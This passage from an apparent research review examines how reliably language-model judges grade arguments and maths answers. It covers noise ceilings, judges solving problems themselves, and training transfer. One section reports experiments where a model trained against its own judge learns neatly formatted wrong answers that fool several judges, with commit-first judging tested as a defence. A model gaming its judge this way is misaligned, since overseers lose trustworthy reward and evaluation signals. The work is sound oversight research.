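Agreement was lower in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, May 2026). In this study, 12 older open models, such as Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, compared 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. In each of 13,952 comparisons, the judge picked the argument that was better in logic, rhetoric or contribution to resolving the dispute, or called a tie. A crowd worker had already made the same comparison.

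Ocampo and colleagues turned these choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument *i* a strength γ*ᵢ* so that

probability that *i* beats *j* = γ*ᵢ* / (γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*).

The argument strengths from the best judge, Llama-70B with three worked examples in its prompt, had a correlation of 0.47 with those from the workers' choices. On single comparisons, the judge matched the worker 53% of the time. Random choices would have matched 36% of the time, and always picking the first argument 47%, so the judge was only 6 percentage points better than a rule that ignores the arguments.

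The study also reports a kappa of 0.493 for this judge, which makes the agreement look better than it was. Kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, so random choices should score about 0, but in this study they score 0.286.

The models agreed with each other much more than with people. The correlation between Llama-70B's strengths and Qwen2.5-72B's was 0.83. One possible explanation is that the workers' ranking was a poor standard for testing any judge. If the two models' rankings had only true quality in common, these correlations would imply that the workers' ranking had a correlation of only about 0.5 with true quality. Another possible explanation is that the models share a bias, such as one toward polished prose. Only one worker judged each pair, so we can't tell from the data how often two workers would have disagreed.

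### How much of the gap is noise?

A judge can't match experts perfectly if the experts' ratings contain errors. Suppose four arguments deserve ratings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but an expert is off by 0.2 each time and rates them 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. A perfect judge would have a correlation of only 0.75 with this expert, or 75 on LMCA's scale.

In general, if the experts' errors are independent,

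highest correlation = √(*V* / (*V* + *E*/*n*)),

where *V* is the variance (a measure of spread) of the deserved ratings, *E* is the variance of one expert's errors, and *n* is the number of experts in the average. In the example, *V* is 0.05 and *E* is 0.04. Using the average of four such experts would raise the limit from 0.75 to 0.91, without any change in the judge.

A typical expert would score below this limit. In the example, a second expert with independent errors of the same size would correlate with the first at about 0.56, because both sets of ratings contain errors. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore estimates two limits, one for a typical person and a stricter one for an ideal model.

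LMCA's ceiling of 85 is the limit for an ideal judge. By the formula above, it implies that errors make up about 28% of the variance in the experts' ratings, since 0.85² is about 0.72. These errors account for 9 of the 26.4 points that Opus 5 missed on the full index, or about a third. If the ceiling is right, the other 17 points are a real shortfall in Opus 5's ratings or consistency.

The ceiling is estimated from a limited set of arguments that more than one person rated. In the most careful part of this work, four to six experts rated about 50 arguments separately and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. In the 2025 version, the experts' first ratings were on average 0.08 to 0.13 away from the final group average, and GPT-5's were 0.17 away, with errors on the different dimensions combined in a weighted average. GPT-5 did worse, but the comparison favors the experts because the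 group average includes their own final ratings.

Some of the noise came from haste. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the dataset, and her ratings were 0.123 away from the final average at first and 0.077 away after she double-checked most of them. The experts had also estimated the proportion of correct statements by eye, which caused large disagreements that were easy to settle. More careful rating could therefore raise the ceiling, even though the questions would remain in dispute.

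In other datasets, noise in the human ratings explains anywhere from very little to nearly all of the apparent gap. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports that an image judge's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the average of four people's scores. Each of those people had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.97, so noise would explain little of a judge's disagreement with their ratings.

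Judges also tend to do worse on items that people disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each response in a set of conversations, and the judge matched the most common label more often when more of them chose it. This could be because the labels are less reliable where people disagree, or because those responses are harder for everyone to assess. But unreliable labels can't explain all of the judge's errors. Even when all five people chose the same label, the judge's agreement with them was only 0.63 on the full rating scale, and 0.93 when it had only two options.

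### Is agreement with experts the same as being right?

These calculations treat anything the experts agree on as correct. If all the experts make the same mistake, their ratings still match, so the estimated ceiling stays high and a judge that avoids the mistake scores lower.

This objection is serious for LMCA because so few people rated its arguments. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and there are only 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the arguments have only one rating. A high score therefore largely means that a judge rates arguments as Cooper does. The other main raters are her co-authors, who use the same rubric.

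The ratings aren't fully independent of LLM judges either. Cooper reviewed her largest disagreements with the strongest judges and sometimes changed her ratings. This probably corrected mistakes, but it couldn't correct any that the judges had also made.

A different group of raters might also have produced different scores. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that three judges' agreement with human labels varied by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points depending on which group supplied the labels. Those labels were preferences between chatbot answers, so the effect on LMCA could be smaller or larger.

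Cooper and colleagues reply that rating arguments makes the task much less subjective, though it can't remove all subjectivity. During their long discussion, they told the raters to change a rating only for a reason about the argument itself, not just because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Many had come from different readings of a text or different standards for how much detail a critique needs. Fewer had come from the raters' philosophical views. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed about its strength.

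This is good evidence that the ratings are more than personal taste, but weaker evidence that they are correct, because colleagues who talk for eight hours may also come to agree on a mistake. The case of the opposite views is the most relevant, but it is a single critique. A stronger test would use raters from rival schools of philosophy who had never worked together. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have given different results.

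Their defense works best for arguments with a definite flaw, such as the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia, and is weaker for arguments that depend on an intuition. One position in the dataset is that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. A critique of this position is that if one person is born without legs and another's government removes their legs at birth, it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four raters gave this critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, and discussion didn't resolve the difference. A judge could give the critique either 0.35 or 0.70 and match at least one expert exactly.

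## Do judges check the reasoning or solve the problem themselves?

A grader can check a solution line by line for mistakes, or solve the problem independently and compare answers. LLM judges often do the second, which helps explain why they do best on questions with a single short answer. But a judge that isn't required to reach its own answer first often accepts a convincing wrong answer to a problem it could have solved.

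Some prompts require the judge to solve the problem before comparing answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints one from Arena-Hard-Auto, a common chatbot benchmark, in which the judge must write its own answer before judging anything and then compare both assistants' answers with it. Such an instruction doesn't always help. On JudgeBench's mathematics pairs, GPT-4o scored higher with a solve-first prompt than with a compare-only prompt, but DeepSeek-R1 scored lower.

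### Rejecting right answers

Zhou and colleagues found signs that judges solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are judging, even when not told to. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and natural language reasoning. Each model answered every problem 64 times and judged a sample of answers from all 15 models. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models got it right.

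Judges accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems in all three subjects. This would happen if judges solved each problem themselves and compared answers, because a judge that got a hard problem wrong would reject a correct answer that differed from its own.

In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one of each color, and the colors are the same in both bags. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. What is the probability that the bags end up with the same contents? Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a color, and the bags match if he picks either of those two, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model got this right. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, also counted 2 favorable outcomes out of 6, but it still gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

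To find out how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution for 39.1% of the answers it wrongly rejected. This is only a rough measure of how often solving and comparing went wrong. GPT-4.1-mini counted any claim about what is true as a partial solution, so the figure may include cases where GPT-4o checked a single step and got it wrong. The figure also leaves out any solution that GPT-4o worked out but didn't write down.

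On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens when judging an answer and 482 when solving the problem itself. It therefore probably didn't work through most of these problems in full before giving a verdict.

### Accepting wrong answers from stronger models

The idea that judges solve the problem themselves and compare answers doesn't explain why they accept so many wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator.

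These rates come from problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the judge's ability to solve them was about the same in both cases. If Qwen2.5-72B had solved each problem independently, it would have had to reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B 83% of the time to accept 83% of that model's wrong answers. The two models come from the same company and may share some weaknesses, but that much overlap seems unlikely when most answers are numbers or formulas.

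Zhou and colleagues think that weak generators make errors that are easier to see. One problem is to find the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama 3.1 8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and gave the probability as 1 instead of 13/18. A judge can catch this contradiction without solving the problem. GPT-4.1-mini checked a large sample of wrong solutions and found fewer contradictions, arithmetic mistakes and missing answers in those from stronger models.

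Filtering answers with a judge can narrow the accuracy gap between a smaller model and a larger one. On the 181 problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was only 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

A model that can solve a problem also isn't necessarily good at judging solutions to it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points. If both had judged by solving each problem themselves and comparing answers, both should have been almost perfect.

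Zhou and colleagues also prompted Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem first and refer to its own solution when judging. It still caught fewer errors when the generator was stronger. The judge made the final decision and could accept an answer that differed from its own.

### Worse than guessing

On hard natural language problems, judges had a balanced accuracy below 50%, which is worse than chance. This can happen when judges solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one given, if the question has only a few options.

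Suppose a question has three options, and the judge always picks one of the two wrong ones at random and accepts only answers that match its pick. It then accepts no correct answers and rejects half of the wrong ones. Its true positive rate is 0% and its true negative rate is 50%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 25%.

More generally, let *s* be the share of questions that the judge solves, and let *c* be the chance that the judge and the generator give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If *s* is the same whether or not the generator was right, then

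true positive rate = *s*,

false positive rate = (1 − *s*) · *c*,

balanced accuracy = (1 + *s* − (1 − *s*) · *c*) / 2.

In the example, *s* is 0 and *c* is 1/2. With ten options that are equally likely to mislead, a judge that never solves the problem would have a balanced accuracy of 44%. When the answer can be any number, wrong answers rarely coincide, so even this judge would score close to 50%. This fits the results, because the below-chance scores appeared in natural language reasoning, which includes three-option questions, but not in mathematics.

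A judge that guesses among three options solves a third of the questions and scores exactly 50%. To score lower, it has to solve fewer questions than it would by guessing. This can happen on the hard questions because they were classed as hard when most models got them wrong, and some of them tend to lead models to a particular mistake.

One of the problems gives four premises: some mammals have teeth, platypuses have no teeth, platypuses are mammals, and humans have teeth. The question is whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The answer in the key is "Uncertain", because nothing in the passage rules out a mammal that is also a reptile. The models chose this answer only 12% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, found the reasoning in a correct response mostly sound but rejected the response because it thought the answer should be "No".

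"No" is arguably a fair answer to the question of whether we can infer something that doesn't follow. If nearly every model gives that answer, *c* is close to 1, and a judge that agrees with them could have a balanced accuracy near zero. Some of the below-chance results may therefore come from confusing questions rather than bad judging.

### Training a model to fool its own judge

Chenyu Zhou tested this more directly in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026). Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems from GSM8K and judged its own answers without seeing the answer key. Zhou then trained the model to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, using the key only to measure the results.

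The generator had to answer in a short format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the generator's accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the pass rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points. So the inflation came from using the judge as the reward, not from the training method.

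The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before. They were neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong. They also fooled judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator's own judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
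| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

Requiring all three judges to accept an answer hardly helped, because Llama alone was almost as strict. After training, all three accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Zhou proves that no voting rule avoids this problem if every judge becomes more likely to accept an answer as it becomes more plausible. If an answer is plausible enough to convince every judge, any rule that follows unanimous votes will accept it.

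Training against the three judges together increased the share of wrong answers that all three accepted, from 41% to 73%, and the share that the separate Qwen3-14B judge accepted, from 56% to 85%.

The effect doesn't occur every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both generator and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five training runs and didn't rise in the other two.

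### Committing to an answer first

Zhou then changed how the judge reached its verdict. Telling Qwen3-4B to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain left its false positive rate at 71.9%. In commit-first judging, the judge had to write its own answer after "My answer:" before comparing it with the candidate answer, and it accepted the candidate only if the two matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%. Across the 128 test problems, the judge went from accepting roughly 64 of about 90 wrong answers to accepting about one.

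The judge could see the candidate answer in both set-ups. Hiding the answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. On the full test set, this blind version accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones. Committing to its own answer first also worked for Llama 3.1 8B, whose false positive rate fell to 3.5%.

We can work out in advance how often such a judge could be fooled. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer independently of the candidate and accepts only an exact match. To accept a wrong answer, the judge has to have produced the same wrong answer itself, so its own solution must be wrong. Therefore,

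false positive rate ≤ 1 − solving accuracy,

where the solving accuracy is for problems that the generator got wrong. The formula for (1 − *s*) · *c* gives the same limit, because *c* can't be more than 1.

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems on its own, so its false positive rate should have been at most about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two solvers rarely make the same arithmetic mistake.

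The 71.9% rate is ten times this limit, so the judge with the recompute prompt can't have been solving the problems independently and accepting only answers that matched its own. Zhou concludes that the candidate answer anchored the judge, shifting the judge's own answer toward it.

Alternatively, this judge may never have properly solved the problem. Zhou's standard judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its prompt listed the score before the explanation. In the Gemma experiments, by contrast, the blind solver had reasoning switched on and could write 2,048 tokens. Some of the improvement from 71.9% to 1.2% could therefore come from having room to work out an answer. The matching rule matters too, because it prevents the judge from accepting an answer that differs from its own correct one.

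The safeguard also worked in training. When Zhou used the blind version as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The generator's accuracy didn't improve, though, so a reward that reliably rejects wrong answers isn't enough to make a model better at mathematics.

### When does committing first work?

Zhou tested commit-first judging mostly on school mathematics, with a generator that wasn't allowed to reason. This made the generator give many wrong answers that the judge could accept. The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed one minus the accuracy, because a judge can't pass more than 100% of the answers. This bound is true by arithmetic, so experiments can't falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments do show how close the gap comes to its maximum. The table gives the figures in percent, with gaps in percentage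 points.

| Generator and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 |

Self-play didn't inflate the pass rate on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. When the generator could reason about mathematics, the gap was only 8.6 points, mainly because the generator gave few wrong answers. The judge still accepted 54% of those wrong answers.

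In the main experiment, the judge solved 93% of the problems and the generator about 20%. In scalable oversight, the judge is often weaker than the generator, and commit-first judging would then reject most correct answers. A judge that can solve only 10% of the problems would accept only about 10% of the correct answers, though its false positive rate might stay low.

Zhou found a related problem in programming. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge selected one as the best, and hidden tests checked whether it worked. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, the share of selected programs it passed was 58.8 percentage points higher than the share that worked. Making it commit to its own solution first widened this gap to 63.7 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same step narrowed the gap for the larger Qwen3-8B from 37.8 to 22.7 points, but Qwen3-14B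 did no better than that.

A gap of more than 20 points is much worse than the results on school mathematics. Programming problems are harder, but another likely reason is that two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge can't check for an exact match and has to decide whether the candidate program would work. Making the judge write a complete program instead of a sketch of its method didn't change the result much.

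### Do judges respond to style?

A rival explanation is that judges respond more to how an answer is written than to whether it is right. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had eight open models decide whether both, one or neither of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. They trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts of four of the judges, using only the sequence of parts of speech in the solutions or only the choice of words. The classifiers predicted about 70% to 75% of the verdicts without following the reasoning.

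The judges said "both correct" 50% to 55% of the time, so a classifier could match them that often just by always predicting that verdict. The same solutions also appeared in many pairs, and sequences of 5 to 13 word types can be distinctive enough to identify a particular text. Unless the training and test data contained different problems, a classifier could have done well partly by recognizing solutions from its training data.

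Predicting a verdict from style also doesn't prove that style caused it. Good and bad solutions tend to be written differently, so style would partly predict the verdicts of even a judge that checked every step. Mahdavi and colleagues' simple classifier, for example, identified whether proofs were correct with 75% accuracy.

Stephan and colleagues also found that judges tend to favor the stronger model's answer even when it is wrong. On hard problems from MATH, Llama 3.1 70B, as judge, gave the right verdict 94.6% of the time when Qwen2.5-14B was right and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B was wrong. When Gemma 2 2B was right and Llama 3.1 70B itself had given the wrong answer, the judge was right in only 14.5% of 62 cases.

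Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. But a judge that solved the problem itself and compared answers would produce the same result. If a strong generator gets a problem wrong and a weak one gets it right, something in the problem probably misleads the judge too. In the 62 cases, the judge had already got the problem wrong as a generator, so it's not surprising that it often preferred the same wrong answer.

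They also compared two ways of using a third model to improve on a pair of answers. The model could either judge the pair or solve the problem itself and join a majority vote. For the four judges they examined most closely, the vote was on average at least as accurate as the judge's choice. So reading the two solutions gave these judges no advantage over adding an answer of their own.

Zhou's results separate the two explanations better, because the text stays the same while the judging method changes. After two of the successful training runs with Gemma, Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it scored them directly. When it had to solve each problem before seeing the answer, it accepted at most 1% of the same answers, which style can't explain. Judges seem to rely on their own answer when they have solved the problem, and otherwise on how plausible the solution looks.

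The prompt's wording can also change the verdicts. When Llama 3.1 8B judged the programs in Zhou's coding experiment, a strict prompt made its pass rate for the chosen programs 11 points too low and a more lenient prompt made it 72 points too high. The programs were the same under both prompts, so the judge can't have been relying mainly on whether they worked.

### Questions that the judge can't answer

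A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers should have trouble with questions it can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025) with 160 business and finance questions written by financial professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers by six models.

One of the finance questions concerns a two-year telephone lease that starts on April 1. The company pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year, a total of $21,000, or $10,500 a year. The expense for the nine months to December 31 is $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 by then, so it has to record the other $4,875 as owed. The arithmetic is easy, but a judge has to know the accounting rule to tell whether an answer is right.

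Without a correct reference answer, judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o used its own answers as the reference, its pairwise agreement with the experts fell on questions it couldn't answer, from a kappa of 0.86 to 0.16, which is only slightly better than guessing.

Giving judges a reference answer written by an expert restored much of the agreement on the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions can't be the whole explanation. With these references, the small model Qwen2.5-7B could judge better than the much stronger GPT-4o without them. This suggests that the main problem was the lack of a correct answer to compare with.

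Judges also trusted wrong references. Krumdick and colleagues edited the expert answers to reach a false conclusion while keeping a similar style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the experts was 0.69 with the correct reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong one.

This matters because references often come from models. MT-Bench originally used GPT-4's answers as references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of those answers were wrong or had invalid reasoning. A judge that compared answers with these references could reject correct work for the same reason that GPT-4o rejected the right answer about Alice and Bob's bags.

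### When there is no single answer to match

Commit-first judging probably can't protect a judge on open-ended questions, because they have no single answer to match. This is an inference from the studies above, which didn't test it. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research and suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer.

Suppose a question has ten equally good answers, and a judge picks one at random as its own. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it will reject 90% of the good ones. If it also accepts different answers that seem equally good, it has to assess their quality directly, and the limit on its false positive rate no longer applies. On a disputed question, even a match is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because two models may share an opinion.

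Existing prompts treat mathematics and open-ended questions differently. *J-Zero* (2026) instructs its judge to work out the answer itself for mathematics. For advice, it instructs the judge to look for usefulness, specificity and sound judgment, but doesn't require it to write its own.

Studies of reference answers offer some indirect evidence for the inference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps a judge when it is the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many. On 500 pairs where the reference was the only acceptable answer, it raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 91.9%. On 310 summaries, where many texts can be correct, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors when given a reference, although under one of the two scoring methods the increase could be due to chance.

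*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found a similar problem with open-ended factual questions. Judges that relied on references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. So a match was good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. The problem would probably be worse for an essay about ethics, because these questions at least had factual answers.

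The inference may also explain why GPT-4o was worse at judging programs than mathematics on JudgeBench, although it was better at solving the programming problems than the mathematics problems. Its own solution would help it check a number, but would help much less with a program written differently.

Proofs pose the same difficulty within mathematics. Every attempt to prove a theorem ends with the same conclusion, so a judge can't reject a bad proof by comparing final answers. In Mahdavi and colleagues' test, GPT-5 accepted flawed proofs even when it had a correct proof to compare them with.

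## How much of the gap comes from training?

LLM judges may do better on mathematics simply because developers train models so heavily on it. Developers can check answers automatically against answer keys, which gives them far more training rewards in mathematics than in most other subjects. The gap on ReasoningJudgeBench widened between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, which fits this explanation. The weakness on proofs fits too, because these rewards usually depend only on the final answer and not on the argument. But Qwen2.5 models, which are strong at mathematics for their size, judged mathematics less accurately than multi-hop questions.

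Even if training causes the gap, the remedy depends on what the judges lack. If a judge never learned to assess legal arguments, for example, it needs a lot of new training material. If it has the ability but doesn't use it when asked for a verdict, a little training should be enough. Experiments suggest that judges already have much of the ability to assess arguments, but training them on verdicts probably can't teach them facts they don't know.

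### Solving problems and judging solutions

If mathematical training explains the gap, practice at solving problems should make a model better at judging solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this with three small Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026). They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another to decide whether its own solutions were right, using an answer key to reward both. Each copy then judged solutions by a different model. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

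| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Practice at solving problems had almost no effect on the smallest judge and made the 3B judge worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems doesn't make a model a better judge. The 7B model doesn't fit this conclusion, because it gained nearly as much from practice at solving as from practice at judging. Larger models may benefit more from solving practice, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

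Training on judging also improved solving. The 7B copy trained only on judging solved 38.4% of the problems on six mathematics tests, compared with 38.9% for the copy trained on solving. The judging copy's solutions were about a quarter as long.

Practice in judging solutions seems to generalize beyond mathematics better than practice in solving problems. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics for 250 steps, then tested it on science, general knowledge, coding, logic and following instructions. When the model spent all 250 steps solving problems, its average score on these tests fell from 74.5% to 73.7%. When it spent the first 145 steps judging solutions, the average rose to 78.1%. However, the tests measured how well the model answered questions, not how well it judged other models' answers.

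### Mathematical judges in other subjects

A more direct test is to train a judge on mathematics and use it on other subjects. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with process reward models, which score each step of a solution between 0 and 1. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice test in 14 subjects, and Llama 3.1 8B answered each one 16 times.

The simplest way to combine the 16 answers is to pick the most common one. A step-scoring model can improve on this by giving more weight to solutions that look sound:

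weight of an answer = sum of the lowest step scores of the solutions that reach it.

Suppose three solutions reach answer B, each with a lowest step score of 0.2, and two reach answer C, each with a lowest step score of 0.7. B wins the plain vote 3 to 2, but C wins 1.4 to 0.6 when each vote is weighted by that score. If the scores are reasonably accurate, the weighted vote should be right more often.

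The table shows the accuracy of both votes, in percent, when the scores came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a model trained on mathematics.

| Subject | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | 67.2 | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | 61.5 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | 60.7 | 2.0 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | 62.3 | 0.7 |
| Law | 35.9 | 36.3 | 0.4 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | 45.2 | 0.3 |
| History | 49.2 | 49.4 | 0.2 |

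The scores helped in physics and chemistry, where solutions involve calculation, but hardly at all in the humanities. The gains in law, philosophy and history are too small to distinguish from zero with at most 150 questions per subject.

Zeng and colleagues then trained their own step-scoring model, VersaPRM, on 84,098 solutions from all 14 subjects. In one comparison on law, VersaPRM beat the plain vote by 7.9 points and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM beat the plain vote by 1.3. So better scores could have helped in law, but the mathematical model did not produce them.

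VersaPRM's gain could have come just from training on MMLU-Pro's format, so Zeng and colleagues trained two more versions on equal amounts of data in that format. One was trained only on mathematics questions and the other on a random mix of subjects. The version trained on the mix did better in the other subjects and slightly better even in mathematics, so the format can't explain the whole gain.

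These results don't establish whether the model trained on mathematics lacked legal knowledge or the ability to follow a legal argument. *ContextPRM* (2025) offers some evidence that the ability to follow arguments matters. It reused VersaPRM's training solutions, but with new labels that also penalized steps for being irrelevant or not following from what came before. The model's input was only the question, the previous step and the current step. In nine subjects far from mathematics, its average gain over the plain vote was 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM, although it did slightly worse than VersaPRM in mathematics.

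A version of ContextPRM trained on a single non-mathematical subject also beat VersaPRM. Training on one subject can't teach a model the facts of the others, so it probably improved a more general ability to check whether one step follows from another. The new labels, written by GPT-4o mini, may also have been more accurate than the old ones, but they added only about half a point when the model received solutions in the usual way, so better labels can't explain the whole improvement.

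Scoring individual steps may itself make judges worse outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of trained judge on the same 14 subjects. The best kind wrote out its reasoning about the whole solution before giving one verdict, and it helped in every subject. Judges that wrote a verdict on each step did much worse, although they had done well in mathematics.

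Long solutions are part of the reason. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will accept 86% of sound solutions with five steps but only 40% of those with 30. A judge that stops at the first mistake also rejects solutions that later correct it. Outside mathematics, a language model usually supplies the labels and often gets them wrong. Step scoring may therefore explain some of the failure to carry over from mathematics to law, but Lee and colleagues didn't train a whole-solution judge only on mathematics and then test it on other subjects.

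### Does training carry over in both directions?

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied transfer in models that answer questions instead of judging answers. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, either mathematics problems or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either an answer key or a reward model that was trained on human preferences and never saw a reference answer. The table shows percentages of correct answers on mathematics and coding tests, and win rates on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests.

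| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Chat training improved performance on mathematics about as much as mathematical training did. Mathematical training also helped with open-ended requests, but much less than chat training did. Changing the reward on the mathematics problems made little difference, so the answer key wasn't the only reason for the smaller gain on open-ended requests. The prompts also had to leave room for answers of different quality.

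Another language model judged the open-ended answers, so the win rates measure its preferences and not necessarily which answers were better. Length and formatting explain only part of chat training's lead, most of which remained after an adjustment for both.

The mathematics results suggest that training mostly drew out an ability the model already had. Chat requests contain little mathematics to learn from, and most of the improvement in mathematics and coding appeared with only 1,000 prompts. Duo and colleagues cite earlier research that similarly concluded that rewarding correct answers mainly makes a model use its existing ways of reasoning more often.

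Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found some transfer from mathematics to physics in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers, such as some equations, are too complex for a simple program to check, with rewards from a 32-billion-parameter judge. The model's average on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%, and its physics score from 15.6% to 18.8%. With a judge that saw reference answers, the physics score reached 19.4%. But the physics problems also ask for equations and similar expressions, so they are much closer to the mathematics problems than philosophy questions would be. The paper also reports gains on open-ended instructions, but those came from separate training on 1,000 chat prompts, so they don't show transfer from mathematics.

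The same study suggests that training a judge can have narrow effects even within mathematics. The model being rewarded reached the 43.4% average when the judge had trained on that model's own solutions. It averaged 41.1% or 40.4% when the judge had trained on other models' solutions, no better than the 41.9% with an untrained judge. These differences are small, but they may mean that the judge partly learned to recognize one model's typical mistakes.

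The gain from training also depended on the judge's size. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by about 10 points but hardly improved a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. This would make sense if training mainly brings out abilities a model already has, and the small model lacks them.

### A few hundred expert ratings

The best evidence of unused ability outside mathematics comes from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which used the experts' ratings of arguments in LMCA. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B to rate a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning first. They left the model's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added ones. They split the data into training and test sets in five ways, one of which left only 343 critiques for training.

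A language model gives every possible next digit a probability, so the researchers could use the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities, as the rating:

rating = Σ *d* · *p*(*d*), for *d* from 0 to 9.

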